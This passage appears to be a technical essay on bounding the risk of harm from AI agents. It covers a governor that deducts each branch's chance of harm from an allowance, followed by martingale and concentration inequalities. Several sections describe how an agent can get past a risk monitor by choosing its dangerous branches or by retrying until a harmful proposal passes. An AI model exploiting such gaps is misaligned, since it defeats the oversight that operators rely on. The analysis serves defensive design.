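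Until then, a branch works in a sandbox, an environment whose external controls make the harm impossible. It may use computing time there but spends none of the allowance. When it asks to deploy code or send data, a separate program called the governor does the following:

1. It checks the request against fixed rules on permissions and destinations.
2. It computes a cap on the chance of harm from this request, given the whole history.
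3. It refuses the request if the cap is larger than what remains of the allowance. Otherwise it subtracts the cap and authorises one execution.

A retry needs a new cap and a new deduction from the allowance. Human approval doesn't bypass the check, because it creates a new request that goes through the same steps. A parent may pass part of its allowance to its children but can't copy it. For example, a parent with 1% could keep 0.4% and give two children 0.3% each.

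The conditional union bound then limits the chance of harm across the whole tree, however many branches the agents create. Wang also shows that charging at activation is never worse than charging at creation if the checks and charges are the same. The branches that act are a subset of those created, so any plan that fits the allowance when charged at creation also fits when charged at activation. All of this depends on the sandbox keeping branches from causing harm before they are activated. If reading customer records would itself count as harm, reading them is an activation and the governor has to charge for it.

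#### The selection problem

Wang gives a counterexample that shows why the cap must account for how the parent chose the branch. Suppose half of all candidate branches have no chance of causing harm and the other half have a chance of $2r$. A risk monitor that reports $r$ for every branch is right on average. But if the parent can tell the groups apart, it might request authority only for the dangerous branches, perhaps because they work on the difficult parts of the task. Each activated branch then has a $2r$ chance of causing harm, twice what the governor counts against the allowance.

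With $r = 1\%$ and an allowance of 5%, the governor would authorise five branches. If all five are from the dangerous group and fail independently, the chance of harm is 9.6%. The monitor's average has not changed, and a test on randomly chosen branches would confirm it. Parents at every level of the tree can filter in this way. The governor therefore needs caps that stay valid after selection. Finding such caps is harder than estimating an average failure rate, and Wang's theorem assumes they are given.

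#### How authority spreads through the tree

Wang also analyses a simplified tree in which nobody enforces a total allowance. Each agent with authority creates $m$ candidates on average, and each candidate independently receives authority with probability $s$. An agent with authority therefore has $\mathcal{R} = ms$ children with authority on average. Each agent with authority causes harm with a small probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of harm anywhere in the tree depends mainly on whether $\mathcal{R}$ is below, at or above 1.

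| Children with authority per agent ($\mathcal{R}$) | Chance of any harm, $p = 0.5\%$ | Chance of any harm, $p = 0.001\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1, the tree has $1/(1-\mathcal{R})$ agents with authority on average. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.6, that average is 2.5, and the total chance of harm is about 2.5 times $p$. When $\mathcal{R}$ is exactly 1, the chance of harm is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p}$, so making each agent 100 times safer makes the tree only about 10 times safer. When $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, the tree may grow forever, with endlessly many independent chances of harm. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.4, the tree grows forever about 51% of the time, and making the individual agents safer barely helps.

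An agent can therefore create many branches at low risk if few of them receive authority. An agent that creates three candidates stays below the critical value if it promotes fewer than one in three on average. For planning, if each activation uses $r$ of the allowance, the expected total charge stays within $\delta$ when $\mathcal{R} \le 1 - r/\delta$. With a charge of 0.1% and an allowance of 1%, $\mathcal{R}$ can be at most 0.9. A real tree can grow far beyond its expected size, so the governor still has to count activations. The branching model also assumes independence, which is unrealistic because branches often share the same AI model and can share its defects. The conditional union bound doesn't need that assumption.

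#### What the simulations show

Both of Wang's numerical studies are synthetic. The figures in the table come from solving an equation, so they confirm the algebra but are not evidence of how often real agents pass on authority.

The other study simulates 200,000 episodes in which a parent generates several candidates and activates the one with the highest noisy score. The allowance is 5% and each charge is 1%, so charging at creation permits at most five candidates. Charging at activation permits any number, and 14 was best in the half of the episodes used for tuning. On the other half, the average net benefit was 0.737 when charging at activation and 0.697 when charging at creation, a gain of 5.75%.

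The size of this gain depends on the assumed costs and the quality of the simulated scores. The study also assumes that a charge of 1% stays valid however many candidates the parent compares. If real candidates sometimes score well because they take a dangerous shortcut, picking the best of 14 could favor dangerous candidates, and the charge would have to rise to stay valid. The simulation leaves out this problem, although Wang's own counterexample describes it.

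### Equal and decreasing allowances

Suppose the operator allows a 1% chance of harm over 10,000 actions. Equal spending gives every action an allowance of one in a million. Decreasing spending can instead give action $i$ an allowance of

$$a_i = \frac{\delta}{i(i+1)} .$$

These allowances add up to $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)$ after $n$ actions, so they never exceed $\delta$, however long the run continues.

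| Action | Equal: allowance per million | Equal: total spent | Decreasing: allowance per million | Decreasing: total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001% | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001% | 91 | 0.909% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.990% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.999% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9999% |

The decreasing rule sets a higher cap than the equal rule for the first 99 actions, which use up 99% of the allowance. At action 10,000 its cap is 10,000 times lower, but the agent may continue after that action, while under the equal rule it has to stop. An operator who doesn't know how long the run will be can also combine the rules, for example by dividing 0.5% equally among the first 10,000 actions, 0.25% among the next 10,000, and so on.

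No rule for dividing the allowance makes the actions safer. If the lowest cap anyone can establish on the chance of harm is one in ten thousand per action, an allowance of 1% covers 100 actions in total. Equal division would permit none, because each action would exceed its share, and the decreasing rule would permit the first nine.

### Adaptive spending

An adaptive rule deducts from the allowance according to the risk of each action. Suppose that 9,950 of the 10,000 actions are reading and drafting in a sandbox, and that the other 50 send or delete something, each with a chance of irreversible harm capped at one in ten thousand. Deducting only for those 50 uses 0.5%, which leaves half of the 1% allowance. The operator doesn't need to know in advance which actions will be risky, because the software checks each deduction against what remains.

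*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents, with a budget for safety costs in place of a probability of harm. Before each step, its software estimates the risk of large costs. If the estimate is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead. If it equals the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and the workflow then stops. If it is higher, the software rejects the step, returns to the earlier state, blocks that action and asks the agent for another.

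Retrying creates the selection problem again. Suppose that for some request, 95% of the agent's proposals are harmful, and the check passes all harmless proposals and 2% of the harmful ones. On a single try, the chance that a harmful action gets through is 1.9%. If the agent keeps making new proposals until one passes, the chance is 27.5%, because harmful proposals make up that share of the ones that pass. A cap for such a system has to cover the whole sequence of tries, or the software has to limit their number.

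### The remaining allowance as a martingale

Under all these rules, the remaining allowance can only fall. A more flexible method lets it rise after some news, provided that it falls enough after other news. Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013) developed this method in *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* for machines such as robots that must limit their chance of collision. They object that fixing the allowance for each moment in advance leads to irrational behaviour, and is too cautious because adding up the risks gives a loose bound. A robot should become more careful than planned if it is surrounded by obstacles, and can be bolder if it reaches open ground.

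They track a risk tolerance $q_t$, which is a martingale between 0 and 1 that starts at the allowance $\delta$. The only other requirement is that $q$ must equal 1 at the end of any run that finishes in failure. The proof that this limits the chance of failure is short. Let $T$ be the end of the run. The indicator of failure is never more than $q_T$, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \mathbb{E}[q_T] = q_0 = \delta .$$

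Conversely, if a way of controlling the robot keeps the chance of failure within $\delta$, a suitable $q$ exists. It is the chance of failure given the history, plus the unused part of $\delta$, and it stops changing if it reaches 1. The method therefore doesn't exclude any acceptable way of controlling the robot, whereas fixed allowances can.

Suppose a robot is allowed a 1% chance of irreversible harm and is equally likely to drift into a cluttered area or an open one. The controller may lower the allowance to 0.2% in the cluttered area and raise it to 1.8% in the open one, because the average is still 1%. If it raises the allowance in the open area but leaves it at 1% in the cluttered one, the overall limit becomes 1.4%. Reallocating the allowance therefore requires the correct probability of ending up in each area. Huynh and colleagues can calculate such probabilities because they assume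 a known mathematical model of the robot's motion and a state that the controller can fully observe. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent, so an operator who raised the allowance whenever the agent seemed to be doing well would be guessing. Subtracting each step's risk from a fixed total requires only an upper limit on that risk.

The martingale does allow one improvement that needs no such model. A harmless outcome gives information, so the tolerance should fall by slightly less than the action's cap. If the tolerance is $q$ and the next action's cap is $h$, the tolerance after a harmless step is $(q-h)/(1-h)$ instead of $q-h$. With an allowance of 50% and a cap of 1% per action, subtraction permits 50 actions and the martingale permits 68. If each action carried the full 1% risk, a 69th would raise the total chance of harm above 50%. With an allowance of 1% and a cap of one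 in a million, the martingale permits 10,050 actions instead of 10,000.

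## Bounding an accumulated total over a fixed number of steps

The conditional union bound suits a harm that must never happen. When harms are small enough for an operator to accept a few, we instead bound the probability that their total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30 and an agent takes 10,000 actions, with software scoring the loss from each between 0 (no harm) and 1 (a deleted contract). Whatever has happened so far, the expected loss on the next action is at most 0.001, so the expected total is at most 10. Losses are never negative, so the total can't fall, and a bound on the probability that the final total reaches 30 also bounds the probability that it reaches 30 at any point in the run.

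Markov's inequality limits the chance of reaching 30 to 10/30, or 33%. That bound is exact only if every run ends at either 0 or 30. This is impossible here because no action can add more than 1 and large losses are unlikely whatever the history. Using those two facts lowers the bound from 33% to a few in a million.

### The exponential-moment method

Let $D_i$ be the loss at step $i$ minus its conditional expectation given the history, and let $S_n = D_1 + \dots + D_n$. The conditional expectations add up to at most 10, so the total loss can reach 30 only if $S_n$ is at least $x = 20$. Let $\lambda$ be any positive number.

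1. $S_n \ge x$ exactly when $e^{\lambda S_n} \ge e^{\lambda x}$. The exponential is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives
$$P(S_n \ge x) \le e^{-\lambda x}\, \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda S_n}] .$$
2. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D_i} \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}] \le K_i$ after every history, where $K_i$ is a fixed number. Averaging over the last step first gives
$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda S_n}] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda S_{n-1}}\, \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D_n} \mid \mathcal{F}_{n-1}]\big] \le K_n\, \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda S_{n-1}}] .$$
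3. Doing the same for each earlier step gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda S_n}] \le K_1 K_2 \cdots K_n$.
4. Choose the $\lambda$ that makes $e^{-\lambda x} K_1 \cdots K_n$ smallest.

The exponential turns the sum into a product, so we can handle one step at a time. As with the conditional union bound, the steps don't have to be independent. Dividing $e^{\lambda S_i}$ by $K_1 \cdots K_i$ produces a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality also gives the same bound on the chance that $S_i$ reaches $x$ at any step up to $n$.

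The inequalities below differ only in how they obtain $K_i$.

### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

The simplest $K_i$ uses only the range of each change. If $D_i$ has mean zero and always lies in an interval of length $c_i$, a result called Hoeffding's lemma gives $K_i = e^{\lambda^2 c_i^2/8}$. The bound becomes

$$\exp\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{8}\sum c_i^2 - \lambda x\right),$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = 4x/\sum c_i^2$. Substituting that value gives the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality:

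$$P(S_n \ge x) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2x^2}{\sum c_i^2}\right).$$

It has three conditions:

- The process is a martingale or a supermartingale.
- The change at step $i$ always lies in an interval of length $c_i$. The history may shift the interval but may not lengthen it.
- The number of steps is fixed.

In the example every $c_i$ is 1, so $\sum c_i^2$ is 10,000 and the best $\lambda$ is 0.008. The exponent is $0.08 - 0.16 = -0.08$, and the bound is $e^{-0.08}$, about 92%. This bound is valid but too weak to be useful, and it is worse than the 33% from Markov's inequality.

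*Stochastic Models for Speciation Events in Phylogenetic trees* uses separate lower and upper limits on each change, which gives a bound of 92%. Some sources, such as Kuszmaul and Qi (2021) in *The Multiplicative Version of Azuma's Inequality, with an Application to Contention Analysis*, give a formula that looks weaker because it allows changes between $-c_i$ and $+c_i$, an interval twice as long. With $c_i = 1$, that formula gives 98%.

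The bound is poor because it must hold even for the most variable losses the interval allows. A loss that is 0 or 1 with equal chance has a variance of 1/4, and the sum of 10,000 independent losses of this kind has a standard deviation of 50, so a deviation of 20 would be ordinary. To lower the bound to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 30 to about 162.

Azuma–Hoeffding works well when changes are about as large as their limits allow. For a backlog that goes up or down by 1 with equal chance at each step, it bounds the chance of a rise of 30 or more in 100 steps at 1.1%, as given earlier, while the variance-based bounds below give about 1.6%.

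The range condition is also often the easiest to check for a learned controller. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) study neural-network controllers with noisy sensors. They train a second network to represent a function of the state that, once the reward is added, never rises in expectation. If this function can change only by a limited amount per step, Hoeffding's inequality for martingales bounds the chance that the total reward lies far outside its expected range. Their runs have no fixed length, so they also assume that the chance of a run lasting $n$ steps or more falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

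### Freedman's inequality

When harms are rare, most steps contribute almost no variance. Freedman (1975), in *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales*, uses the sum of the conditional variances as an intrinsic measure of time for a martingale. By this measure, 10,000 nearly harmless steps may add up to no more than a few risky ones.

The inequality requires that $D_i$ never exceeds 1 and that the conditional variances sum to at most $V$ in every possible run. It sets no lower limit on $D_i$. The blog post *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality* derives the one-step factor as follows.

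1. The function $(e^u - 1 - u)/u^2$ increases with $u$. Since $\lambda D_i \le \lambda$, this gives
$$e^{\lambda D_i} \le 1 + \lambda D_i + (e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda) D_i^2 .$$
2. Take the conditional expectation. The middle term vanishes because $D_i$ has mean zero, and $D_i^2$ becomes the conditional variance $V_i$.
3. Since $1 + u \le e^u$, the factor is at most $e^{(e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda) V_i}$.

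The variances may depend on the history, so these factors aren't fixed numbers as they were in the general method. Dividing by them still leaves a supermartingale, and their product is at most $e^{(e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda)V}$ in every run. The best choice is $\lambda = \ln(1 + x/V)$, which gives

$$P(S_k \ge x \text{ for some } k \le n) \le e^{-V H(x/V)}, \qquad H(t) = (1+t)\ln(1+t) - t .$$

This is the Bennett form, named after a result for independent variables. *The spectral gap of dense random regular graphs* (2016) notes that $H(t) \ge \frac{t^2}{2(1+t/3)}$, which turns it into the simpler Bernstein form that many people call Freedman's inequality:

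$$P(S_k \ge x \text{ for some } k \le n) \le \exp\left(-\frac{x^2/2}{V + x/3}\right).$$

The example doesn't state a variance, but the cap on the mean supplies one. A loss $X$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $X^2 \le X$, so its conditional variance is at most its conditional mean, 0.001. Over 10,000 steps, $V = 10$. The standard deviation of the total is therefore at most 3.2, and a deviation of 20 is more than six standard deviations. The Bernstein form gives

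$$\exp\left(-\frac{200}{10 + 6.67}\right) = e^{-12},$$

about 6 in a million. For the Bennett form, $H(2) = 3\ln 3 - 2 = 1.296$, and $e^{-12.96}$ is about 2.4 in a million.

An operator can also fix the allowed failure probability $\delta$ and solve for the deviation. *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) gives a version in which, when no change is larger than 1, the deviation exceeds $\sqrt{2V\ln(1/\delta)} + \frac{2}{3}\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. For $\delta$ = 1%, the deviation bound is 12.7, so a threshold of 23 is enough, compared with 162 under Azuma–Hoeffding.

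### A Poisson-type bound for losses that are never negative

There is a shorter route to the figure of 2.4 in a million that never mentions variance. On the interval from 0 to 1, the curve $e^{\lambda X}$ lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so $e^{\lambda X} \le 1 + (e^\lambda - 1)X$. If the conditional mean is at most $a_i$, the conditional expectation of $e^{\lambda X}$ is at most $e^{(e^\lambda - 1)a_i}$. Let $\mu$ be the sum of the caps $a_i$. The chance that the total reaches $b$ is then at most

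$$e^{\mu(e^\lambda - 1) - \lambda b} .$$

With $\mu = 10$ and $b = 30$, choosing $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a bound of 200 in a million, and $\lambda = 1$ gives 2.7 in a million. The best choice is $\lambda = \ln(b/\mu) = \ln 3$, about 1.10, where the exponent is $20 - 32.96 = -12.96$. The bound rises to 38 in a million at $\lambda = 1.5$ and is larger than 1 at $\lambda = 2$. The operator has to fix $\lambda$ before the run, but the best value depends only on $\mu$ and $b$.

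Kuszmaul and Qi prove this bound for losses between 0 and any $c$, along with a simpler version that gives 45 in a million here. They also show that the individual caps may depend on the history, as long as they add up to at most $\mu$ in every run. Software can therefore deduct the expected loss of each action from a budget of 10, just as Wang's governor deducted chances of harm from an allowance. The bound is 2.4 in a million whether the agent uses the budget on 50 actions with an expected loss of 0.2 each or spreads it over a million actions. Azuma–Hoeffding gives a bound of 99.9% for a million actions, because its bound gets worse with every step, even a harmless one.

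With $\mu = 0.5$ and $b = 10$, the same method gives a Poisson-type bound of about one in a billion on the chance that the mailbox agent reaches 10 unapproved deletions, compared with 5% from Markov's inequality. This bound assumes that the agent deletes at most one message per action and that the cap holds after every history.

#### How close the bound is to the truth

*Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law* (Freedman, 1973) shows that if each of many dependent events has a small conditional probability given the past, and those probabilities add up to nearly a constant, the number of events that happen is nearly Poisson. If each loss in the example is 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, independently of the rest, the chance of reaching 30 is about 0.25 in a million, so the bound of 2.4 in a million is about ten times the actual probability. *On the Missing Factor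 in Some Concentration Inequalities for Martingales* (Kuchibhotla, 2024) recovers a factor that Freedman-style bounds lose and obtains near-optimal results.

Losses that depend on the history can make the total more likely to reach 30, so 0.25 in a million is not a bound. Suppose the total is 29 with 1,000 actions left. If each remaining loss is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, the chance of reaching 30 is 63%. If each remaining loss is exactly 0.001, the conditional mean is the same but the total is certain to reach 30.

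### Choosing an inequality

The choice depends on what the operator can establish. All the bounds below are for the same example.

| What the operator knows | Inequality | Chance of reaching 30 is at most |
|---|---|---|
| The expected total is at most 10 | Markov | 33% |
| The cap on the mean holds after every history, and each loss lies between 0 and 1, but the proof uses only the length of that range | Azuma–Hoeffding | 92% |
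| Changes never exceed their expected value by more than 1, and the variances add up to at most 10 in every run | Freedman, Bernstein form | 6 in a million |
| Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the caps on their means add up to at most 10 in every run | Poisson-type | 2.4 in a million |

For losses that are never negative, the bound in the last row is usually the one to try first. Freedman's inequality is better when the operator can show that the variance is much smaller than the mean. If the variances added up to at most 1 instead of 10, perhaps because nearly all losses were tiny, the Bernstein form would give a bound of about 5 in a trillion. Freedman's inequality also works for processes that can fall, such as the backlog.

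It is also worth comparing the two with Ville's inequality if the risk process has a natural limit. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) tracks a function of a machine's state that is at least zero while the machine is safe. The paper tests its bounds on a simulated walking robot. Suppose this function starts at 5, can't exceed 10, never falls in expectation, and never lands more than 1 below its expected value. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of it falling below zero by 50%. If the standard deviation of each step is 0.1, Freedman's inequality gives 0.3% over 100 steps. If it is 1, Freedman's gives 88%, so Ville's bound is tighter.

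#### The largest possible loss

According to *Proportionally Fair Matching via Randomized Rounding* (2024), Freedman's inequality depends less severely on the largest possible change than Azuma–Hoeffding does. The dependence is still strong. If one action could cause a loss of 10 instead of 1, with the same cap of 0.001 on the mean, the exponent in the Poisson-type bound would shrink by a factor of ten and the bound would rise to 27%. In the earlier example, where a lost newsletter counted as 1 and a lost contract as 100, the expected total was also 10. No inequality could give a bound below about 5% for a threshold of 30 in that example, because a single lost contract crosses the threshold and the chance of losing one was about 5%.

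Sometimes the limit on a loss holds with high probability but not with certainty. *On the method of typical bounded differences* (2012) points out that an oversized step may be unlikely after every history yet always possible. One remedy is to count any loss above 1 as 1, apply the inequality to these reduced losses, and add the chance that at least one loss exceeds 1. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of a loss above 1, these chances add up to 1% over the run, which is more than a thousand times the Freedman bound. Heavy-tailed losses, which have no useful limit, need different methods.

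The same addition works when the variance limit might fail, because Freedman's inequality bounds the chance of a crossing while the accumulated variance is at most $V$. A variant in *Exponential inequalities for martingales with applications* (2015) replaces the conditional variances with the squares of the observed changes, which the operator can compute from a log if the expected losses are known. This variant requires a lower limit on each change instead of an upper one, and it covers only crossings that happen while the sum of squares is below a chosen level.

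### When the cap on the mean is wrong

The bounds of a few in a million depend heavily on the figure of 0.001. Suppose the operator believes that figure, but the true conditional mean is higher on every step. The table shows the bound each inequality would give with the correct mean, and the actual chance when the losses are independent and each is 0 or 1.

| True mean per step | Expected total | Azuma–Hoeffding | Freedman (Bernstein form) | Poisson-type | Actual chance, independent losses |
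|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 92% | 6 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0.25 in a million |
| 0.0015 | 15 | 96% | 0.36% | 0.30% | 0.04% |
| 0.002 | 20 | 98% | 12% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.003 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

If the true value is three times the cap, the expected total equals the threshold, so the deviation $x$ is zero and every inequality gives a bound of 100%. An operator who reported 2.4 in a million would then face a chance of about one in two of exceeding the threshold, more than 200,000 times higher. Even if the true value is only 1.5 times the cap, the Freedman bound rises about 600-fold.

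The error matters less if it affects only some of the steps. If the mean is 0.003 on 1,000 of the steps and 0.001 on the others, the expected total is 12, and Freedman's inequality gives a bound of $e^{-9}$, about 120 in a million.

A correct average over test runs can also hide the error, as it did with the easy and hard tasks earlier. Suppose half of all runs contain only easy work and cause no losses, while the other half have a mean loss of 0.002 per step. The average over runs is still 0.001, and Markov's 33% bound is still valid because it needs only the expected total. If the losses within a run are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is about 1%, more than 1,000 times the Freedman bound.

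## Bounding the chance of ever crossing when the run has no fixed end

The Azuma–Hoeffding bound needs a fixed number of steps, and the Freedman and Poisson-type bounds need a fixed total budget. A mailbox agent that the company never plans to switch off has neither, so we need either a threshold that rises over time or a risk process that tends to fall.

### Checking an endpoint bound at every step

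Suppose a process $S_t$ starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 with equal chance at each step. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that $S_t$ is at least $2.72\sqrt{t}$ away from 0 at a given step $t$ is at most 5%. If an operator checks at every step, the chance of a crossing at one or more checks is bounded by the sum of these 5% limits, which reaches 100% after 20 checks.

The sum overstates the risk because $S_t$ barely changes between neighbouring steps, but the chance of ever being outside still tends to 100%. Nearly all of the movement in $S_t$ by step 10,000 happens after step 100, and nearly all of the movement by step 1,000,000 happens after step 10,000. Checks spaced this far apart are therefore nearly independent, each with about a 0.7% chance of finding the process outside, and an endless run has infinitely many of them.

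Under the law of the iterated logarithm, as used in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), $|S_t|$ keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t}$ when each step has a standard deviation of 1. That level eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{t}$, so a boundary for an endless run has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t}$.

One fix is to divide the 5% among the steps, as with the decreasing allowances for irreversible harm. If step $t$ gets a share of $\delta/(t(t+1))$, the boundary holds for an endless run, but at step 1,000,000 it is about 7,900 instead of 2,716. Ville's inequality gives a boundary below 4,000 at the same step.

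### Ville's inequality and its proof

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if $M_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, then for any $b > 1$

$$P(M_t \ge b \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{b} .$$

*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) proves the bound in a few lines by stopping the process at its first crossing.

1. Let $T$ be the first step at which $M_t \ge b$, with $T = \infty$ if this never happens. Freeze the process at step $T$, so that it keeps the value $M_T$ from then on.
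2. The history shows whether the process is already frozen. If it is, the next change is zero. If it isn't, the expected change is at most zero. The frozen process is therefore also a supermartingale, and its expected value is at most 1 at every step.
3. If $M$ reached $b$ at any time up to step $n$, the frozen process is still at $b$ or higher at step $n$. Markov's inequality then gives $P(T \le n) \le 1/b$.
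4. The bound is the same for every $n$, so it also covers an endless run.

Like the deletion count, the frozen process stays past the threshold once it crosses, so a bound on the chance that it is past the threshold at a given step also bounds the chance that the original process has crossed by that step.

### Where the slack comes from

De la Peña and colleagues turn the inequality into an equation. For every finite number of steps $N$,

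$$1 = b\,P(T \le N) + V + D + R .$$

- $V$ is the expected *overshoot*, the amount by which the process exceeds $b$ when it crosses. Paths that don't cross count as zero.
- $D$ is the expected *predictable decrease*, the total downward drift before the crossing.
- $R$ is the expected value left at step $N$ on paths that have not crossed. Paths that have crossed count as zero.

The proof uses the same frozen process. Its expected value at step $N$ is $1 - D$, where $D$ is its accumulated downward drift. Splitting the paths into those that crossed and those that didn't, we can also write this expected value as $b\,P(T \le N) + V + R$. Since $V$, $D$ and $R$ are never negative, dropping them gives Ville's inequality. In the earlier one-step example for Markov's inequality, $D$ is 0.3, the difference between the starting value of 1 and the expected value of 0.7.

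Three of their examples each have only one kind of slack.

| Process, starting at 1 | Level $b$ | Ville's bound | True chance of crossing | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles or drops to 0 with equal chance | 3 | 33% | 25% | Overshoot: it lands on 4 |
| Doubles with chance 1/4, otherwise drops to 0 | 4 | 25% | 6.25% | Predictable decrease |
| Moves once to a random value between 0 and 2, then stays | 3 | 33% | 0% | Paths keep their value without crossing |

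The equation also bounds the risk that remains after a finite run, since the chance of ever crossing lies between $P(T \le N)$ and $P(T \le N) + R/b$. De la Peña and colleagues simulated a million paths of a test martingale with $b = 20$, for which Ville's bound is 5%. By step 200, about 2.5% of the paths had crossed, and the upper end of the range was 4.7%. By step 2,000, the range had narrowed to between 4.42% and 4.44%, and nearly all of the remaining gap below 5% was due to overshoot. These figures are simulation estimates, so they have some sampling error.

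A known minimum also tightens the bound. If the process never falls below $\varepsilon$, applying Ville's inequality to $M_t - \varepsilon$ gives the bound $(1-\varepsilon)/(b-\varepsilon)$. For a process that never falls below 1/2, the bound on reaching 2 is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

### A straight line from the exponential method

The exponential-moment method turns $S_t$, the total deviation of the losses from their conditional expectations, into a nonnegative supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies. Howard and colleagues write this exponential supermartingale as

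$$L_t = \exp(\lambda S_t - \psi(\lambda) V_t) .$$

Here $V_t$ measures how much the process could have varied so far, and $\psi$ depends on what the operator knows about each change. If every change is between −1 and 1, then $\psi(\lambda) = \lambda^2/2$ and $V_t = t$. Under Freedman's conditions, $\psi(\lambda) = e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda$ and $V_t$ is the sum of the conditional variances.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that $L_t$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ to $\delta$. Taking logarithms, $L_t \ge 1/\delta$ means

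$$S_t \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\psi(\lambda)}{\lambda} V_t .$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in $V_t$, and for each $\lambda$, the probability that $S_t$ ever reaches that line is at most $\delta$. For changes between −1 and 1, the line $a + bt$ corresponds to $\lambda = 2b$, and solving for $\delta$ gives $e^{-2ab}$. This is Blackwell's bound, which appeared earlier without a proof.

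But a line is a poor boundary for a long run, because it rises at a constant rate while the typical size of $S_t$ grows only like $\sqrt{t}$. A line that suits step 1,000 reaches about 43,000 by step 1,000,000, where the standard deviation of $S_t$ is at most 1,000.

### Mixtures and time-blocks

Each $\lambda$ suits one time scale, but the operator has to choose it before the run. Two standard methods cover all time scales at once.

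A *mixture* averages the supermartingales for many values of $\lambda$, with weights fixed in advance. An average of nonnegative supermartingales that start at 1 is another one, so Ville's inequality still applies. With weights that follow a bell curve around zero with variance $1/\rho$, the average has a simple formula, which Wu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares*, derives in a more general form. For changes between −1 and 1 it is

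$$M_t = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{t+\rho}}\; \exp\left(\frac{S_t^2}{2(t+\rho)}\right).$$

Setting this equal to $1/\delta$ and solving for $S_t$ gives a curved boundary:

$$|S_t| = \sqrt{(t+\rho)\left(2\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\left(1+\frac{t}{\rho}\right)\right)} .$$

The operator chooses $\rho$ according to the run lengths that matter most.

The other method, which statisticians call stitching, divides the run into *time-blocks*, each perhaps twice as long as the one before. Each block has its own line and its own share of the failure allowance. This costs much less than giving every step a share, because a million steps fit into 20 blocks. If block $k$ gets a share of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, the twentieth gets $\delta/420$, while the millionth step would get about $\delta/10^{12}$. *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (2026) describes stitching as a mixture whose integral somebody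 has cut into blocks. Howard and colleagues use it to derive an explicit boundary for a similar process:

$$1.7\sqrt{t\left(\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln\frac{10.4}{\delta}\right)} .$$

The table compares these boundaries when $\delta$ = 5% and the changes lie between −1 and 1. The line is tuned to step 1,000, and the mixture uses $\rho = 100$.

| Step | Hoeffding, valid at one chosen step | Line, valid at all steps | Mixture, valid at all steps | Time-blocks, valid at all steps |
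|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 47 | 37 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 86 | 96 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 272 | 472 | 327 | 421 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,716 | 42,990 | 3,899 | 4,340 |

At these steps the mixture is between 12% and 44% higher than the boundary for a single step. The time-block boundary grows at the slowest rate that the law of the iterated logarithm permits, but it is lower than this mixture only after about 80 million steps. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) calls such rates mostly of theoretical interest for this reason. Every whole-path boundary divides the same total failure probability across the run, so one that is tighter late in the run must be looser early.

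All of these boundaries rise without limit. They show that the losses stay close to their expected total, but that total also grows if every action carries some risk. Bounding the chance of ever crossing a fixed threshold on an endless run requires something that pulls the risk process down.

### The ruin bound

Insurance mathematicians have studied this problem since 1903, when the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced his model of an insurer. The insurer starts with a reserve $u$, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims at random times. It is ruined if its net loss, the claims paid minus the premiums collected, ever exceeds $u$. Premiums exceed claims on average, so the net loss has negative drift.

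Let $Y_i$ be the change in a risk process at step $i$, and let $S_t = Y_1 + \dots + Y_t$. Suppose that some $\theta > 0$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Y_i} \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}] \le 1 \quad \text{after every history.}$$

1. Given the history, the expected value of $e^{\theta S_t}$ is $e^{\theta S_{t-1}}$ times a factor of at most 1. So $e^{\theta S_t}$ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1.
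2. $S_t$ reaches $u$ exactly when $e^{\theta S_t}$ reaches $e^{\theta u}$.
3. Ville's inequality gives
$$P(S_t \ge u \text{ for some } t) \le e^{-\theta u} .$$

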